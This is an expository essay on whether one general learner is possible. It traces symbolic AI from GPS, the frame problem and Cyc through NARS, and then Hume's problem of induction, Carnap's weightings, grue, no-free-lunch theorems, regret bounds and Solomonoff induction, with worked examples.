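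Ernst and Newell found that generality depended heavily on how the program represented problems. A richer notation let them state more kinds of task, but the program still had to be able to find differences and match operators in that notation. Its problem-solving power did not grow as much as its range, and most of the tasks were puzzles that people find fairly easy. A person had already turned every task into objects, operators and differences. The study is therefore good evidence that one method can work across subjects, but much weaker evidence that it can handle a subject nobody has prepared for it.

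### Putting the knowledge into sentences

McCarthy wanted to make the preparation easier. Adding a new subject to GPS meant writing new code, which took someone who knew how the program worked. *Programs with Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1960) proposed the Advice Taker, a program that people could improve simply by telling it things. Its rules of inference would be general, and everything else it knew, including advice on how to solve problems, would be written as sentences in a formal language. McCarthy ultimately wanted a machine that learned from experience as well as people do, but he thought a program had to be capable of being told something before it could learn it.

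His example was a trip to the airport by someone sitting at a desk at home. He listed sixteen premises, which included these:

- I am at my desk, my desk is at home, and my car is at home.
- My home and the airport are both in the county.
- If *x* is at *y* and *y* is at *z*, then *x* is at *z*.
- I can walk between any two things at home, and drive between any two places in the county if I am at my car.
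- Whoever has gone to a place is at that place.
- I want to be at the airport.

The remaining premises included general rules about action. For example, if one action leads to a second situation and another leads from there to a third, then doing both leads to the third. From all sixteen premises, the program could deduce that walking to the car and then driving would get the traveller to the airport. It would finally deduce the command to walk to the car, and carry it out.

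McCarthy argued that only two of the premises, the goal and the traveller's present position, were particular to this trip. Any machine able to find its way about should already have the rest in memory. But a machine with common sense would also have a vast number of other sentences there, and would have to pick out these sixteen. McCarthy wrote that any intelligence in the system would lie in the procedures for choosing premises, not in the deductions. He sketched a filing scheme in which a goal such as "I want to be at *x*" would point to useful facts about travel, but he had not yet programmed it.

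Bar-Hillel, who heard the talk, said it belonged in a "Journal of Half-Baked Ideas". One of his objections was to McCarthy's third premise above, which sounds like common sense but is false on a natural reading. If "at" means "very near", as it seems to when a person is at a desk, then the premise would make everything near everything else, through chains of things that are each near the next.

### What an action leaves unchanged

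The airport premises have another gap, because they do not mention time. When the traveller reaches the airport, "I am at my desk" is still among the premises, and a deduction never removes a premise. In 1969 McCarthy and Patrick Hayes dealt with this in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* by attaching every changeable fact to a situation. We can write "the car is at home in situation *s*" as

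At(*car*, *home*, *s*),

and the situation after walking as Result(*walk*, *s*). A rule can then say that walking to the car puts the traveller at the car in the new situation.

Unfortunately, it no longer follows that the car is still there. No law of logic prevents a car from vanishing when its owner gets up from a desk, so the programmer has to add

At(*car*, *home*, *s*) → At(*car*, *home*, Result(*walk*, *s*)).

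The program must also be told that walking does not move the airport, unlock the house or empty the fuel tank. McCarthy and Hayes noticed that *n* actions and *m* changeable facts may require up to *n* × *m* statements that something stays the same. With 100 actions and 1,000 facts, that is up to 100,000 statements. The *frame problem* is how to express what an action leaves unchanged without writing out every such statement.

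This problem did not arise in GPS, because its operators changed certain features of an object and the program kept the rest. STRIPS, a planning program that Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson published in 1971, used the same idea. For each action, the programmer listed the facts it made true and the facts it made false, and the program treated all other facts as unchanged. This worked well when the lists were complete, but the assumption that nothing else changed was built into the program's machinery, where the program could not reason about it.

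Logicians tried to express the assumption as a rule that facts persist unless there is reason to think otherwise. This requires a *non-monotonic* logic, whose inferences are not deductive because a new premise can cancel an earlier conclusion. For example, learning that a thief was in the street cancels the conclusion that the car is still at home.

Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott showed in the mid-1980s that the rule could also fail to give an answer. In their example, someone loads a gun, waits, and then fires it at a man called Fred. By default, the gun stays loaded and Fred stays alive. These cannot both hold, because a shot from a loaded gun kills. People conclude that Fred dies, but the formal rule also allows a story in which the gun somehow becomes unloaded during the wait and Fred survives. Each story breaks the default once, so the rule gives no basis for choosing between them.

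In 1991, Raymond Reiter found a solution that works in many cases. It uses one rule for each changeable fact, listing everything that can change that fact. For instance, the car is at a place after an action if and only if the action moved it there, or it was already there and the action did not move it away. This replaces up to *n* × *m* sentences with about *m*, and the conclusions follow by ordinary deduction. But each list has to be complete. If the programmer forgets about tow trucks, the program will deduce with certainty that a towed car is still where its owner left it.

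### McDermott's critique

Hayes had meanwhile proposed a much larger project in his *Naive Physics Manifesto* of 1978. Researchers would write down, in first-order logic, what ordinary people know about liquids, solids, movement and so on, before worrying about how a program would use it. Supporters of this approach became known as *logicists*. Reichgelt (1987) lists McCarthy and Hayes among them, "and indeed Drew McDermott himself".

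In *A Critique of Pure Reason* (1987), McDermott explained why he had given up on the approach of writing down the facts first. The approach makes sense only if logic determines what a reasoner should do with those facts. He argued that this would require most reasoning to be deductive, or nearly so, and that most reasoning is not. Even if malaria implies fever, for example, a physician cannot deduce malaria from a fever and has to weigh it against other explanations. People also seldom have premises that prove a plan will work. McDermott considered six ways to rescue the logicist position, including non-monotonic logic, and found none adequate. He concluded that researchers cannot study knowledge separately from the programs that use it.

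*Computational Intelligence* published McDermott's paper with a set of replies, and some of his critics thought he had still understated the problems with logic. Among them, Bobrow and Stefik (1987), in *Searching Beyond Reason*, compared him to a child who has worked out that there is no Santa Claus but does not want to believe it.

Others wanted to save part of the programme. Doyle (1987), in *Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology*, largely agreed that most reasoning is not deductive, but he wanted to keep the logicists' method because logic can state exactly what a theory of thinking claims, even if thinking doesn't consist of proofs. Nilsson (1987), in *Logic and Artificial Intelligence*, defended logic as a language for knowledge but expected successful systems to combine it with other techniques. McCarthy, in his private *Notes on McDermott's Critique of Pure Reason* (1986), agreed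 that Hayes's project was "on the wrong track", but he blamed its basic concepts. Hayes had described everything in terms of regions of space and time, which McCarthy thought needlessly complicated most everyday reasoning about physical things.

McDermott's argument seriously weakens the idea that an intelligent system could work by deduction from a list of facts. It is less effective against the idea that general rules of some other kind could be enough, since weighing explanations might itself follow the same rules in medicine and in car repair. McDermott also did not deny that a program needs to know a great deal.

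### The knowledge principle and Cyc

By then another group of researchers had decided that rules of reasoning mattered much less than knowledge. Newell (1983), in *Intellectual Issues in the History of AI*, observed that AI proceeds largely by taking on one task after another, crudely at first and then with refinements. Medical diagnosis was one such task, and the best programs for it contained hundreds of rules from specialists.

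Edward Feigenbaum was the leading advocate of this approach. Moews and Shrager recount that he was a student in Simon's class in January 1956 when Simon announced that he and Newell had invented "a thinking machine" over Christmas. By 1977 Feigenbaum was arguing that a program's power comes mainly from the knowledge it contains about its task, and only secondarily from its inference methods.

His evidence included MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and colleagues at Stanford developed in the 1970s to recommend treatment for bacterial infections. It had about 500 rules, each linking findings such as the shape of a bacterium to a conclusion with a certain strength. A simple general procedure worked backwards through the rules from a possible diagnosis to the findings that would support it. In a 1979 test on ten cases of meningitis, outside specialists judged 65% of MYCIN's recommendations acceptable,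 compared with 42.5% to 62.5% of those from five members of Stanford's medical faculty.

The Stanford researchers then removed the medical rules and kept the procedure, which they called EMYCIN, for "empty MYCIN". It could do nothing without rules, which supports Feigenbaum's claim. But the experiment also shows that the procedure was general, since the programmers could make it interpret tests of lung function by adding new rules, without rewriting the procedure itself.

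These *expert systems* failed badly outside their subjects. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist, liked to say that a program for skin diseases might diagnose a rusty car with measles. In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1991), Lenat and Feigenbaum argued that a system performs at a high level mainly because of its specific knowledge, including methods and rules of thumb as well as facts. They called this the *knowledge principle*. They thought each task has thresholds: a program needs a certain amount of knowledge even to state the problem, more to be competent, and still more to be an expert.

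Lenat and Feigenbaum added a *breadth hypothesis*, which holds that a system in an unexpected situation has to fall back on more general knowledge or draw analogies with distant subjects. For example, a program that knew that cars are not alive could have avoided diagnosing one with measles. They therefore rejected the search for a small set of powerful learning rules that could start from almost nothing. They wanted people to enter common sense by hand until the machine knew enough to learn the rest by reading, which they expected to happen in the mid-1990s.

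Lenat had begun this work in 1984, in a project called Cyc. Its staff used a logical language to write down facts that books seldom mention, such as that a person can't be in two places at once and that people are usually awake when they eat. They soon found that a single consistent list wasn't enough. Vampires do not exist, but answering questions about *Dracula* requires reasoning as if they do. Cyc therefore divides its knowledge into contexts, called microtheories, and only statements within the same context have to be consistent.

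General deduction was also too slow for a collection of this size, so Lenat, who had expected to supply the facts by hand, ended up supplying many of the methods too. In a 2023 paper with Gary Marcus, he described more than 1,100 specialised reasoning modules in Cyc, each of which handles some kind of problem quickly. When Cyc reasoned too slowly in a new application, the team would ask human experts how they avoided the long chain of steps, and often turned the answer into another module.

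Yuxi Liu's retrospective *Cyc* (2025) puts the project's total at about 30 million assertions, 2,000 person-years of work and 200 million dollars. Cyc had practical uses, such as helping medical researchers at the Cleveland Clinic find groups of patients who met a study's requirements. But Liu judged that its commercial work resembled that of other expert systems, and found no sign of Cyc taking over its own education. It had not done so when Lenat died in 2023.

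The failure is hard to interpret, partly because the company behind Cyc published few results that outsiders could check. Thirty million sentences may have been too few, or sentences may be a poor form for much of what people know. The project is still strong evidence against the prediction that a large enough stock of hand-written premises would lead to rapid learning. It does not refute the knowledge principle, since a system could get its knowledge in some other way.

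### A built-in logic with no built-in facts

Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, has spent more than thirty years on NARS, the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System, which divides logic from knowledge differently. Its language, rules of inference and method of allocating time and memory are fixed, but its knowledge of any subject has to come from experience, which may include sentences that people give it. Wang defines intelligence as adapting with insufficient knowledge and resources. NARS can therefore revise any of its beliefs about the world, and it may have to answer before it has processed all its knowledge.

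In NARS, a statement's truth value consists of two numbers that summarise the evidence so far. If *w* is the amount of evidence and *w*⁺ is the part in favour, then

frequency *f* = *w*⁺ / *w*, and confidence *c* = *w* / (*w* + *k*).

The constant *k* is usually 1. Confidence rises towards 1 as evidence accumulates but never reaches it.

Suppose 24 malaria patients have taken a certain drug and 18 have recovered. The statement "malaria patients recover with this drug" has a frequency of 18/24 = 0.75 and a confidence of 24/25 = 0.96. Suppose also that four travellers came back from a certain region with a fever, and all four turned out to have malaria. "Feverish travellers from this region are malaria patients" has a frequency of 1 and a confidence of 4/5 = 0.8. NARS can combine the two to reach a conclusion about whether feverish travellers from the region recover with the drug. Its rule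 for this kind of chain multiplies the frequencies, and multiplies both frequencies and both confidences to get the new confidence:

*f* = 0.75 × 1 = 0.75

*c* = 0.75 × 1 × 0.96 × 0.8 = 0.576

A confidence of 0.576 corresponds to about 1.4 observed cases, so this conclusion has much less evidence behind it than either premise. If ten such travellers then took the drug and only three recovered, NARS would pool the evidence, and the frequency would fall to about 0.35. Wang calls the first step deduction, although it is not deduction in the strict sense. Other rules cover generalising from shared cases and guessing at explanations, the kinds of reasoning McDermott said the logicists had left out. Those rules give weaker conclusions. With *k* = 1, a single step of generalisation never gives a confidence above 0.5.

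NARS has worked for several kinds of small task. Patrick Hammer and colleagues used a version of it to detect unusual events in street traffic, with a neural network to recognise the cars and pedestrians. In 2023 Ali Beikmohammadi and Sindri Magnússon compared another version with Q-learning, a standard method of reinforcement learning, on simple games and navigation problems. NARS was competitive, particularly where actions had uncertain results.

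Nobody has shown NARS learning a subject as large as medicine from experience, or reaching anything like a person's range. Its designers still choose how experience enters the system. In the traffic work, another program labelled the objects before NARS received them. In the example above, somebody had to describe the patients as "feverish travellers from this region" before any rule could apply. Describing them differently, for example by age or by the month they fell ill, would have led the same logic to different predictions.

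## Can logic alone justify learning from experience?

Any system that learns has to treat past cases as a guide to new ones. NARS does so by counting the evidence for and against a statement, and a physician does so by expecting a drug that cured two hundred patients to cure the next one. Deduction does not obviously justify this step, and philosophers have been looking since the eighteenth century for something that does.

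### Hume's problem

In *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding* (1748), David Hume divided reasoning into two kinds. Demonstrative reasoning concerns relations between ideas, as in geometry, and denying its conclusions leads to a contradiction. Probable reasoning concerns matters of fact and depends on experience. Hume argued that neither kind can justify inferences from past cases to future ones.

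In Hume's example, bread has nourished the people who ate it so far. We can suppose without contradiction that the next loaf will not, so the inference that it will is not valid, however many past loaves we include in the premises. Better reasoning wouldn't help. Hume held that even Adam, with perfect reason but no experience, could not have inferred from the transparency of water that it would suffocate him.

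The inference becomes valid if we add the premise that the future will resemble the past, but then we need a reason to believe that premise. Deduction can't provide one, since nature could change its course without contradiction. It would be circular to argue that the future has always resembled the past up to now, because inferring future cases from past ones already assumes the premise.

Hume thought that people learn from experience out of habit, not because of any argument, and that only "a fool or madman" would dispute the authority of experience. Bertrand Russell was more worried, and wrote that if Hume's problem has no solution, "there is no intellectual difference between sanity and insanity".

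Henderson's *The Problem of Induction* describes one possible response to Hume, who showed that no deduction can make it certain that the next loaf of bread will nourish. Perhaps a deduction could still show that this is highly probable.

### Carnap's two weightings

Carnap tried to build a logic that would do this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*, he gave most of his time to the project from 1942 until his death in 1970. His starting point, as Carnap, in *On Inductive Logic* (1945), explained it, was that evidence implies a hypothesis if the hypothesis is true in every possible situation where the evidence is true. If it is true in only some of those situations, the evidence implies it partially, and we can ask to what degree. To get a number, we give each possible situation a positive weight, with the weights adding up to 1. Then

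probability of the hypothesis given the evidence = (weight of the situations where both are true) / (weight of the situations where the evidence is true).

Suppose someone draws three balls from an urn, and each is red (R) or blue (B). The first two are red. How probable is it that the third is red too? The table shows three ways to weight the eight possible sequences.

| Sequence | Equal weight on each sequence | Equal weight on each number of reds | A weighting that expects change |
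|---|---|---|---|
| RRR | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/16 |
| RRB | 1/8 | 1/12 | 3/16 |
| RBR, BRR, RBB, BRB | 1/8 each | 1/12 each | 1/8 each |
| BBR | 1/8 | 1/12 | 3/16 |
| BBB | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/16 |
| **Probability of a third red after two reds** | **1/2** | **3/4** | **1/4** |

Only RRR and RRB fit the evidence. In the first weighting they have equal weight, so the answer is 1/2, the same as before the first draw. We have learned nothing from the two reds, nor would we from a thousand reds in a longer series.

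The second weighting gives each possible total (no reds, one, two or three) a probability of 1/4, divided equally among the sequences that produce it. RRR is the only sequence with three reds, so it gets the whole 1/4, while RRB is one of three sequences with two reds and gets 1/12. After two reds, the probability of a third is therefore 1/4 divided by (1/4 + 1/12), or 3/4. Pierre-Simon Laplace had reached the same figure with his rule of succession, under which the probability of another red after *r* reds in *n* draws is (*r* + 1)/(*n* + 2).

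I made up the third weighting to show how much freedom there is. Someone who used it would take two reds as a sign that blue was due. All three weightings obey the laws of probability. In *Statistical and Inductive Probability*, Carnap (1955) told readers to write any sixteen fractions that added up to 1 beside the sixteen sequences of four draws. Each choice gives exactly one inductive method.

Carnap favoured the second weighting. He rejected the first because it amounts to "the principle never to let our past experiences influence our expectations". Boole had noticed this in 1854. Carnap's reason is a good one only if we should learn from experience, which is what Hume questioned. Treating possibilities equally when we know nothing about them doesn't settle the choice, because the first weighting treats sequences equally and the second treats totals equally.

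Carnap later described a range of methods. For two colours, after *r* reds in *n* draws, the probability of another red is (*r* + *k*)/(*n* + 2*k*), where *k* is any positive number. After two reds in two draws, *k* = 1 gives 3/4, *k* = 10 gives about 0.55 and *k* = 0.1 gives about 0.95. A small *k* suits a world where the urns mostly hold one colour, and a large *k* suits one where they are mostly mixed. Which world we live in is a matter of fact. Henderson reports that philosophers have largely abandoned the search for a *prior* (the probabilities a reasoner starts with) that reason alone could justify. Many now see probability theory as a kind of logic that takes the prior as one of its premises.

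### Goodman's "grue"

Even someone who accepts Carnap's second weighting has to decide which words to use. The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed this with an invented word, *grue*. A thing is grue if it is green and first examined before a certain future date, or if it is blue and not examined before that date. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. If we project "green" into the future, we expect emeralds first examined after the date to be green, but if we project "grue", we expect them to be blue.

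The same trick works on the urn. We can call a ball *rue* if it is one of the first two drawn and is red, or if it is drawn later and is blue. The first two balls, both red, are then both rue. If we give equal weight to each possible number of rue balls, the probability that the third is rue is 3/4. But a third ball that is rue is blue, so the same evidence and the same rule now give a probability of 1/4 for a third red ball, instead of 3/4.

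Carnap proposed excluding words whose definitions mention particular times or places. Goodman replied that which words these are depends on the words one starts with. Let *bleen* mean the reverse of grue, so that something is bleen if it is blue and examined before the date, or green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before the date, and bleen otherwise", and would think "green" was the word that mentioned a date. Goodman suggested trusting the words that people have used successfully in past predictions. That is sensible advice, but it comes from experience rather than logic.

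### A no-free-lunch theorem

In 1996 the computer scientist David Wolpert published theorems that seem to express Hume's doubts mathematically. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives a version that needs only counting. There are *n* possible inputs, each with one of *k* possible outputs. A learner sees the correct outputs for *m* of the inputs and must guess the output for one it hasn't seen. The theorem is that every learner is right exactly 1/*k* of the time when we average over all possible functions from inputs to outputs, weighting each equally.

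1. Sort the functions into groups, so that all the functions in a group agree on the *m* inputs the learner has seen. The other *n* − *m* outputs can be anything, so each group has *k*^(*n*−*m*) functions.
2. The learner sees the same data for every function in a group, so it makes the same guess.
3. That guess is correct for *k*^(*n*−*m*−1) functions in the group, because fixing one more output leaves *n* − *m* − 1 open.
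4. The guess is therefore correct for 1/*k* of the group. This holds for every group, and so for all the functions together.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, use porridge as an example. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds of bowl. Suppose a learner has tried six kinds and found them all nasty. Four possibilities remain for the other two kinds: both are nasty, both are tasty, or only the first or only the second is tasty. Whatever the learner predicts for these two kinds, it will be right about both in one case, about one in two cases, and about neither in the fourth. Averaged over the four cases, predicting "nasty" is no more accurate than predicting "tasty".

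Wolpert concluded that "all algorithms are equivalent, on average". Programmers often choose between learning methods by *cross-validation*, testing each on data they held back and keeping the one that does best. According to Wolpert, this has no more formal justification than keeping the one that does worst. He did not say that both ways of choosing work equally well in practice.

The urn is a small case of this theorem. The inputs are the first, second and third draws, and the outputs are red and blue. The eight functions are the eight sequences, and giving them equal weight is Carnap's first weighting. After seeing two of the three outputs, the learner has a 1/2 chance of being right about the third.

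Ebtekar and colleagues point out that learning how to learn is also a learning problem, so the theorem applies to it too. This holds whether a learner gets its assumptions from earlier problems or from evolution. They imagine a population of creatures, each born with a fixed function that maps every whole number from 0 to 18 to a number in the same range. Each day brings one number, and only the creatures that answer with the same number survive. The first three numbers are 4, 8 and 11. The survivors include creatures that always repeat the number, but also creatures that calculate *x*³ − 4*x*² − 6*x* + 9 and give the remainder after dividing by 19. That formula gives the right answer for 4, 8 and 11, but for 0 it gives 9. If the population starts with every possible function in equal numbers, only one in 19 of the survivors will get through a fourth day with a new number, the same fraction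 as on the first day.

### Most possible worlds have no pattern

Giving every function the same weight is a very strong assumption, though it may look like assuming nothing. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) explains why in terms of compression. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string of digits is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A very short program can print a million alternating 0s and 1s. But there are far fewer short programs than long strings, so most strings have no program much shorter than themselves. Fewer than one in 500,000 strings of 1,000 binary digits can be shortened by even 20 digits. An average over all functions is therefore almost entirely an average over functions with no pattern to find.

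Real data are different. Goldblum and colleagues trained neural networks to predict the labels in a range of datasets, and used the networks to compress most of those labels to well below their original size. They also gave image-recognition networks tables of data on subjects such as airline delays, with each column turned into a pixel. These networks are designed for images, where neighbouring pixels are related. The columns of such tables have no meaningful neighbours, but the networks still predicted well. In another experiment, the language model GPT-3 gave much higher probabilities to number sequences with short formulas, such as 0, 3, 8, 15, than to ones that need long formulas. Even untrained versions of the older model GPT-2, with random settings, gave higher probabilities to simple, repetitive strings than to complex ones.

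Goldblum and colleagues conclude that data in many subjects tend to follow simple patterns, that neural networks are biased toward such patterns, and that the no-free-lunch theorems "should play no part" in debates about how to build learners. Their experiments are good evidence that one learner can work in many subjects, but they don't answer Hume's objection. People tend to collect data where they expect to find a pattern, and concluding that the next dataset will be like the ones already collected is itself an induction. The bias the networks had before training came from how engineers designed them, not from logic.

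Measuring simplicity by program length raises the same problem as "green", because the length depends on the programming language. A language with a short command for "grue" would make "all emeralds are grue" the simpler hypothesis. Ray Solomonoff's prior gives more weight to data that short programs can produce, so it requires a choice of language.

Defenders of learning had tried to show that the world is not uniformly random, but got stuck because any evidence for this comes from experience. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that the burden of proof is on Wolpert, since he never justified giving all functions equal weight in his average. The philosopher Gerhard Schurz made a similar point, using endless sequences of 0s and 1s to show that equal weighting is hardly open-minded. Someone who gives equal probability to all sequences of the same length is certain in advance, with probability 1,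 that no computer program could generate the sequence they are about to see.

A weaker theorem still holds, and it doesn't rely on an average. For any rule that turns data into predictions, there is some situation where it does badly and another rule does well. A learner therefore needs an *inductive bias*, which is whatever makes it prefer some generalisations to others that fit the data equally well. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that this is less alarming than it sounds, because many standard methods use both data and a model, which is a set of hypotheses supplied by the user. Theorists can then prove that a method does well if the model is a good one. They can prove this for cross-validation but not for its opposite.

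They also draw on the philosopher Elliott Sober's argument that Hume confused two claims. Every induction needs some assumption about the world, but that doesn't mean every induction needs the same one. A physician who expects a drug to work again relies on facts about drugs and infections, not on the uniformity of nature as a whole. This account is closer to how scientists argue. But the physician's assumptions rest on earlier inductions, which had assumptions of their own, so the problem changes from circular reasoning to a regress with no clear beginning.

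In *The Relativity of AGI* (January 2026), Majumdar used the no-free-lunch theorems to argue that nobody can call a system a general learner without saying which tasks it will meet and how often. Suppose a system scores 90% on ninety-nine kinds of task and 10% on the hundredth. Its average is about 89% if all the tasks are equally common, but 10% if it meets only the hundredth kind. One of Majumdar's theorems is that a system's lowest possible average, over all mixtures of tasks, equals its score on its worst task.

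This is correct, but the theorem doesn't imply that the worst score must be low. A system that did well on every task in some large family would do well on every mixture of them, and we could reasonably call it general within that family. Majumdar's argument does count against claims of generality that don't specify any tasks, a problem that also arose in the exchange between LeCun and Hassabis.

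### Induction and its rivals

Hans Reichenbach, a philosopher and contemporary of Carnap, accepted Hume's argument and looked for a different kind of justification for induction. He compared induction to an operation on a very sick patient. The physician doesn't know whether the operation will work, but knows that if anything can save the patient, the operation can. Reichenbach argued that if there is a stable frequency to find, people who keep projecting the frequency they have observed will eventually get close to it. However, many other rules would also get there eventually. It may take a very long time, and a method such as fortune-telling might predict better in the meantime.

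Schurz defends induction by applying it to the methods of prediction themselves. His *meta-inductivist* records how well every available method has done, whether science, astrology or tossing a coin, and combines their predictions, giving more weight to methods with better records. If the fortune-teller's predictions turn out to be good, the meta-inductivist will follow them.

Sterkenburg (2026) notes in *Solomonoff Induction* that the mathematics behind this comes from the study of *prediction with expert advice*. The key quantity is *regret*, how much worse a predictor has done than the best method in its pool. In one simple version, there are *N* methods and *T* rounds, and each prediction is right or wrong. Every method starts with a weight of 1. Whenever a method is wrong, the predictor multiplies that method's weight by e^(−*η*), where *η* is a small positive number. In each round,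 the predictor picks a method at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and copies its prediction.

Let *L* be the predictor's expected number of errors and *L*\* the number made by the best method.

1. The total weight starts at *N*. At the end, the best method alone still has a weight of e^(−*ηL*\*), so the total is at least that large.
2. If the predictor has a chance *p* of making an error in some round, then methods with a share *p* of the total weight are wrong, and the total shrinks to 1 − *p* + *p*e^(−*η*) of what it was. This factor is never more than e^(−*ηp* + *η*²/8). After *T* rounds, the total is therefore at most *N*e^(−*ηL* + *η*²*T*/8).
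3. Putting these together and taking logarithms gives *L* − *L*\* ≤ (ln *N*)/*η* + *ηT*/8.
4. The right-hand side is smallest when *η* = √(8 ln *N* / *T*), which gives

*L* − *L*\* ≤ √(*T* ln *N* / 2).

With 10 methods and 10,000 rounds, each error reduces a method's weight by about 4%, and the predictor's expected number of errors is at most about 107 more than the best method's, or roughly one extra error per hundred predictions. With a hundred times as many rounds, the limit is only ten times as high, so the limit per prediction shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows.

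The proof doesn't assume that the future will resemble the past. It holds for any sequence of outcomes, including a patternless one. So deduction can justify a way of learning from experience, though only by comparison with other methods. In a world without patterns, the predictor and all its rivals do badly, which is why the result doesn't conflict with the no-free-lunch theorem. Schurz adds that inductive methods have the best record so far, so a meta-inductivist should now rely on them. This is a reason to use induction, but not to believe that any particular prediction is true.

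A method that does nearly as well as the best one available may still do badly. If the best of the ten methods makes 4,900 errors in 10,000 yes-or-no predictions, the guarantee allows an expected 5,007 errors, which is more than the 5,000 expected from tossing a coin. A physician in 1750 might have kept records on ten ways to predict which fever patients would survive, such as the colour of their urine or the phase of the moon. The physician would have predicted nearly as well as the best of the ten, but none of them took bacteria into account.

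Adding methods to the pool raises the limit on excess errors surprisingly little. Over 10,000 rounds, the limit is 107 with ten methods and 263 with a million. But a pool of every possible list of 10,000 yes-or-no predictions would be too large to help. Although it would certainly contain a perfect list, it would have 2^10,000 members, and the limit would be 5,887 errors, which is worse than tossing a coin. The predictor therefore has to leave out most methods or give them less weight before any of them has a record.

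## Can one learner succeed in every world with computable laws?

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff, an American pioneer of artificial intelligence, proposed a way to set the starting weights in a pool of prediction methods. His pool contains every possible computer program, and shorter programs get more weight. This method, now called *Solomonoff induction*, is the most exact proposal so far for a general pattern-finder. It has no built-in facts about any subject, yet it learns to predict any data that a computable law produces.

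The learner sees a series of bits (0s and 1s) and gives a probability for the next one. This covers many prediction problems, because people can code almost any record as bits. A hospital could write 1 for each patient who recovers and 0 for each who does not, or it could code whole case histories.

### Programs as hypotheses

A *Turing machine* is a simple mathematical model of a computer, with fixed rules and unlimited memory. A *universal machine* can imitate any other Turing machine when given a description of it, much as one laptop can run many kinds of software. Its programs are strings of bits, so each has a length. In Solomonoff's theory, the machine writes its output one bit at a time and never erases any, and some programs write forever.

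The Kolmogorov complexity *K* of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. For a law of nature, *K* is the length of the shortest program that calculates the law's probabilities.

Solomonoff's prior probability for data *x* is

*M*(*x*) = the sum of 2^(−length of *p*) over all programs *p* whose output begins with *x*.

The sum leaves out programs that only add unused bits to the end of a shorter one. Suppose someone writes a program by tossing a fair coin for each bit. A particular 12-bit program then has probability 2^(−12), and *M*(*x*) is the probability that the machine's output will begin with *x*. To get the probability that the next bit is a 1, the learner divides *M*(*x* followed by 1) by *M*(*x*).

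Giving equal weight to every sequence of data made learning impossible in the urn example. Solomonoff in effect gives equal weight to every *program* of some great length, which makes learning possible. A 12-bit program can be extended to 100 bits in 2⁸⁸ ways, all with the same output, while a 45-bit program can be extended in only 2⁵⁵ ways. Short programs therefore get more weight without a separate rule favouring simplicity.

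Suppose the data so far are 40 bits long and the machine has these three programs, with lengths chosen for illustration.

| Program | Length | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Print 01 over and over, forever | 12 bits | about 1 in 4,000 |
| Print 01 twenty times, then 1s forever | 22 bits | about 1 in 4 million |
| Copy out the bits that come after this command | 5 bits, plus the 40 bits of data | about 1 in 35 trillion |

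If the data are 0101…01, all three programs can produce them, and *M* is about 2^(−12). If the data are irregular, only the copying program works, and *M* is 2^(−45). The repeating string is therefore more than eight billion times as probable as the irregular one.

The learner's predictions for the two strings also differ. After the repeating string, the first program continues with a 0 and the second with a 1. The first has 1,024 times the weight of the second, so the learner gives a 0 a probability of 99.9%. After the irregular string, copying one more bit makes the program one bit longer whether that bit is a 0 or a 1, so each has a probability of 50%. A real universal machine has infinitely many other programs, but the shortest ones that fit the data usually affect the prediction most.

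A program that breaks a pattern has to specify where the break comes, and some places are easier to specify than others. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) point out in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* that the learner gives a 0 a slightly higher, though still tiny, probability after a million 1s in a row than after 982,093 of them, because a million is a simpler number.

The prior also repairs a weakness in Carnap's favoured weighting. Suppose a million people have malaria, and the first thousand examined all carry the parasite. Under Laplace's rule of succession, the probability that all million carry it is only about 0.1% (1,001/1,000,001). The rule gives each possible total the same starting probability, so "all of them" starts at about one in a million. Solomonoff's prior starts it much higher because, if 1 stands for a carrier, "always print 1" is a very short program. His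 learner therefore soon comes to believe the general law.

### How fast it learns

If the true law is deterministic and the learner always guesses the more probable bit, it makes at most *K* errors, however long the data continue, where *K* is the law's complexity in bits. Each error eliminates programs that held at least half the remaining weight. The total weight starts at no more than 1 and never falls below the weight of the true program, which is 2^(−*K*), so it can halve at most *K* times.

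Most medical laws are not deterministic. A law might give one kind of patient an 80% chance of recovery and another kind 30%. The learner's error at each step is then the difference between its probability for the next bit and the law's. In 1978 Solomonoff proved that the expected total of the squared errors, over an endless series of predictions, is at most

(ln 2 / 2) × *K*,

or about 0.35 for each bit of the law's complexity, apart from a constant that depends on the machine. Hutter (2001), in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, calls this the key result that justifies the method for long sequences of low complexity. *Ultimate Intelligence Part I* (2015) gives the form with the factor of ½, which applies after an adjustment that makes the probabilities of 0 and 1 add up to exactly 1. (Some programs stop writing, so the unadjusted sum can be lower.)

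The proof takes four steps.

1. The true law is one of the learner's hypotheses, with a weight of about 2^(−*K*). The learner's probability for any data is therefore at least 2^(−*K*) times the probability that the true law gives them.
2. The logarithm of the ratio between the law's probability and the learner's is therefore at most *K* ln 2, however long the data are.
3. That logarithm is a sum with one term for each bit. If the data come from the true law, the expected value of each term is at least twice the squared error on that bit.
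4. Twice the expected total squared error is therefore at most *K* ln 2.

For a law of 1,000 bits, about as long as 125 typed characters, the limit is about 347. The learner can be wrong by 50 percentage points at most about 1,400 times, or by 10 points at most about 35,000 times. Over a million patients, its typical error would be at most about 2 percentage points.

The bound limits the total error but doesn't determine when the errors occur. Rathmanner and Hutter imagine data that consist of one complicated image repeated forever. The law's program is about a million bits long because it must contain the image, so the bound allows a total squared error of about 350,000. But once the learner has seen the image, a few more bits are enough to describe the law, and nearly all the error has already occurred.

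This partly answers Hume, because the learner does not assume that the future will resemble the past. If the law changes after the ten-thousandth patient, the pool still contains a program that describes the change. That program is longer than one with no change, so the limit on the learner's errors is higher.

### From prediction to action

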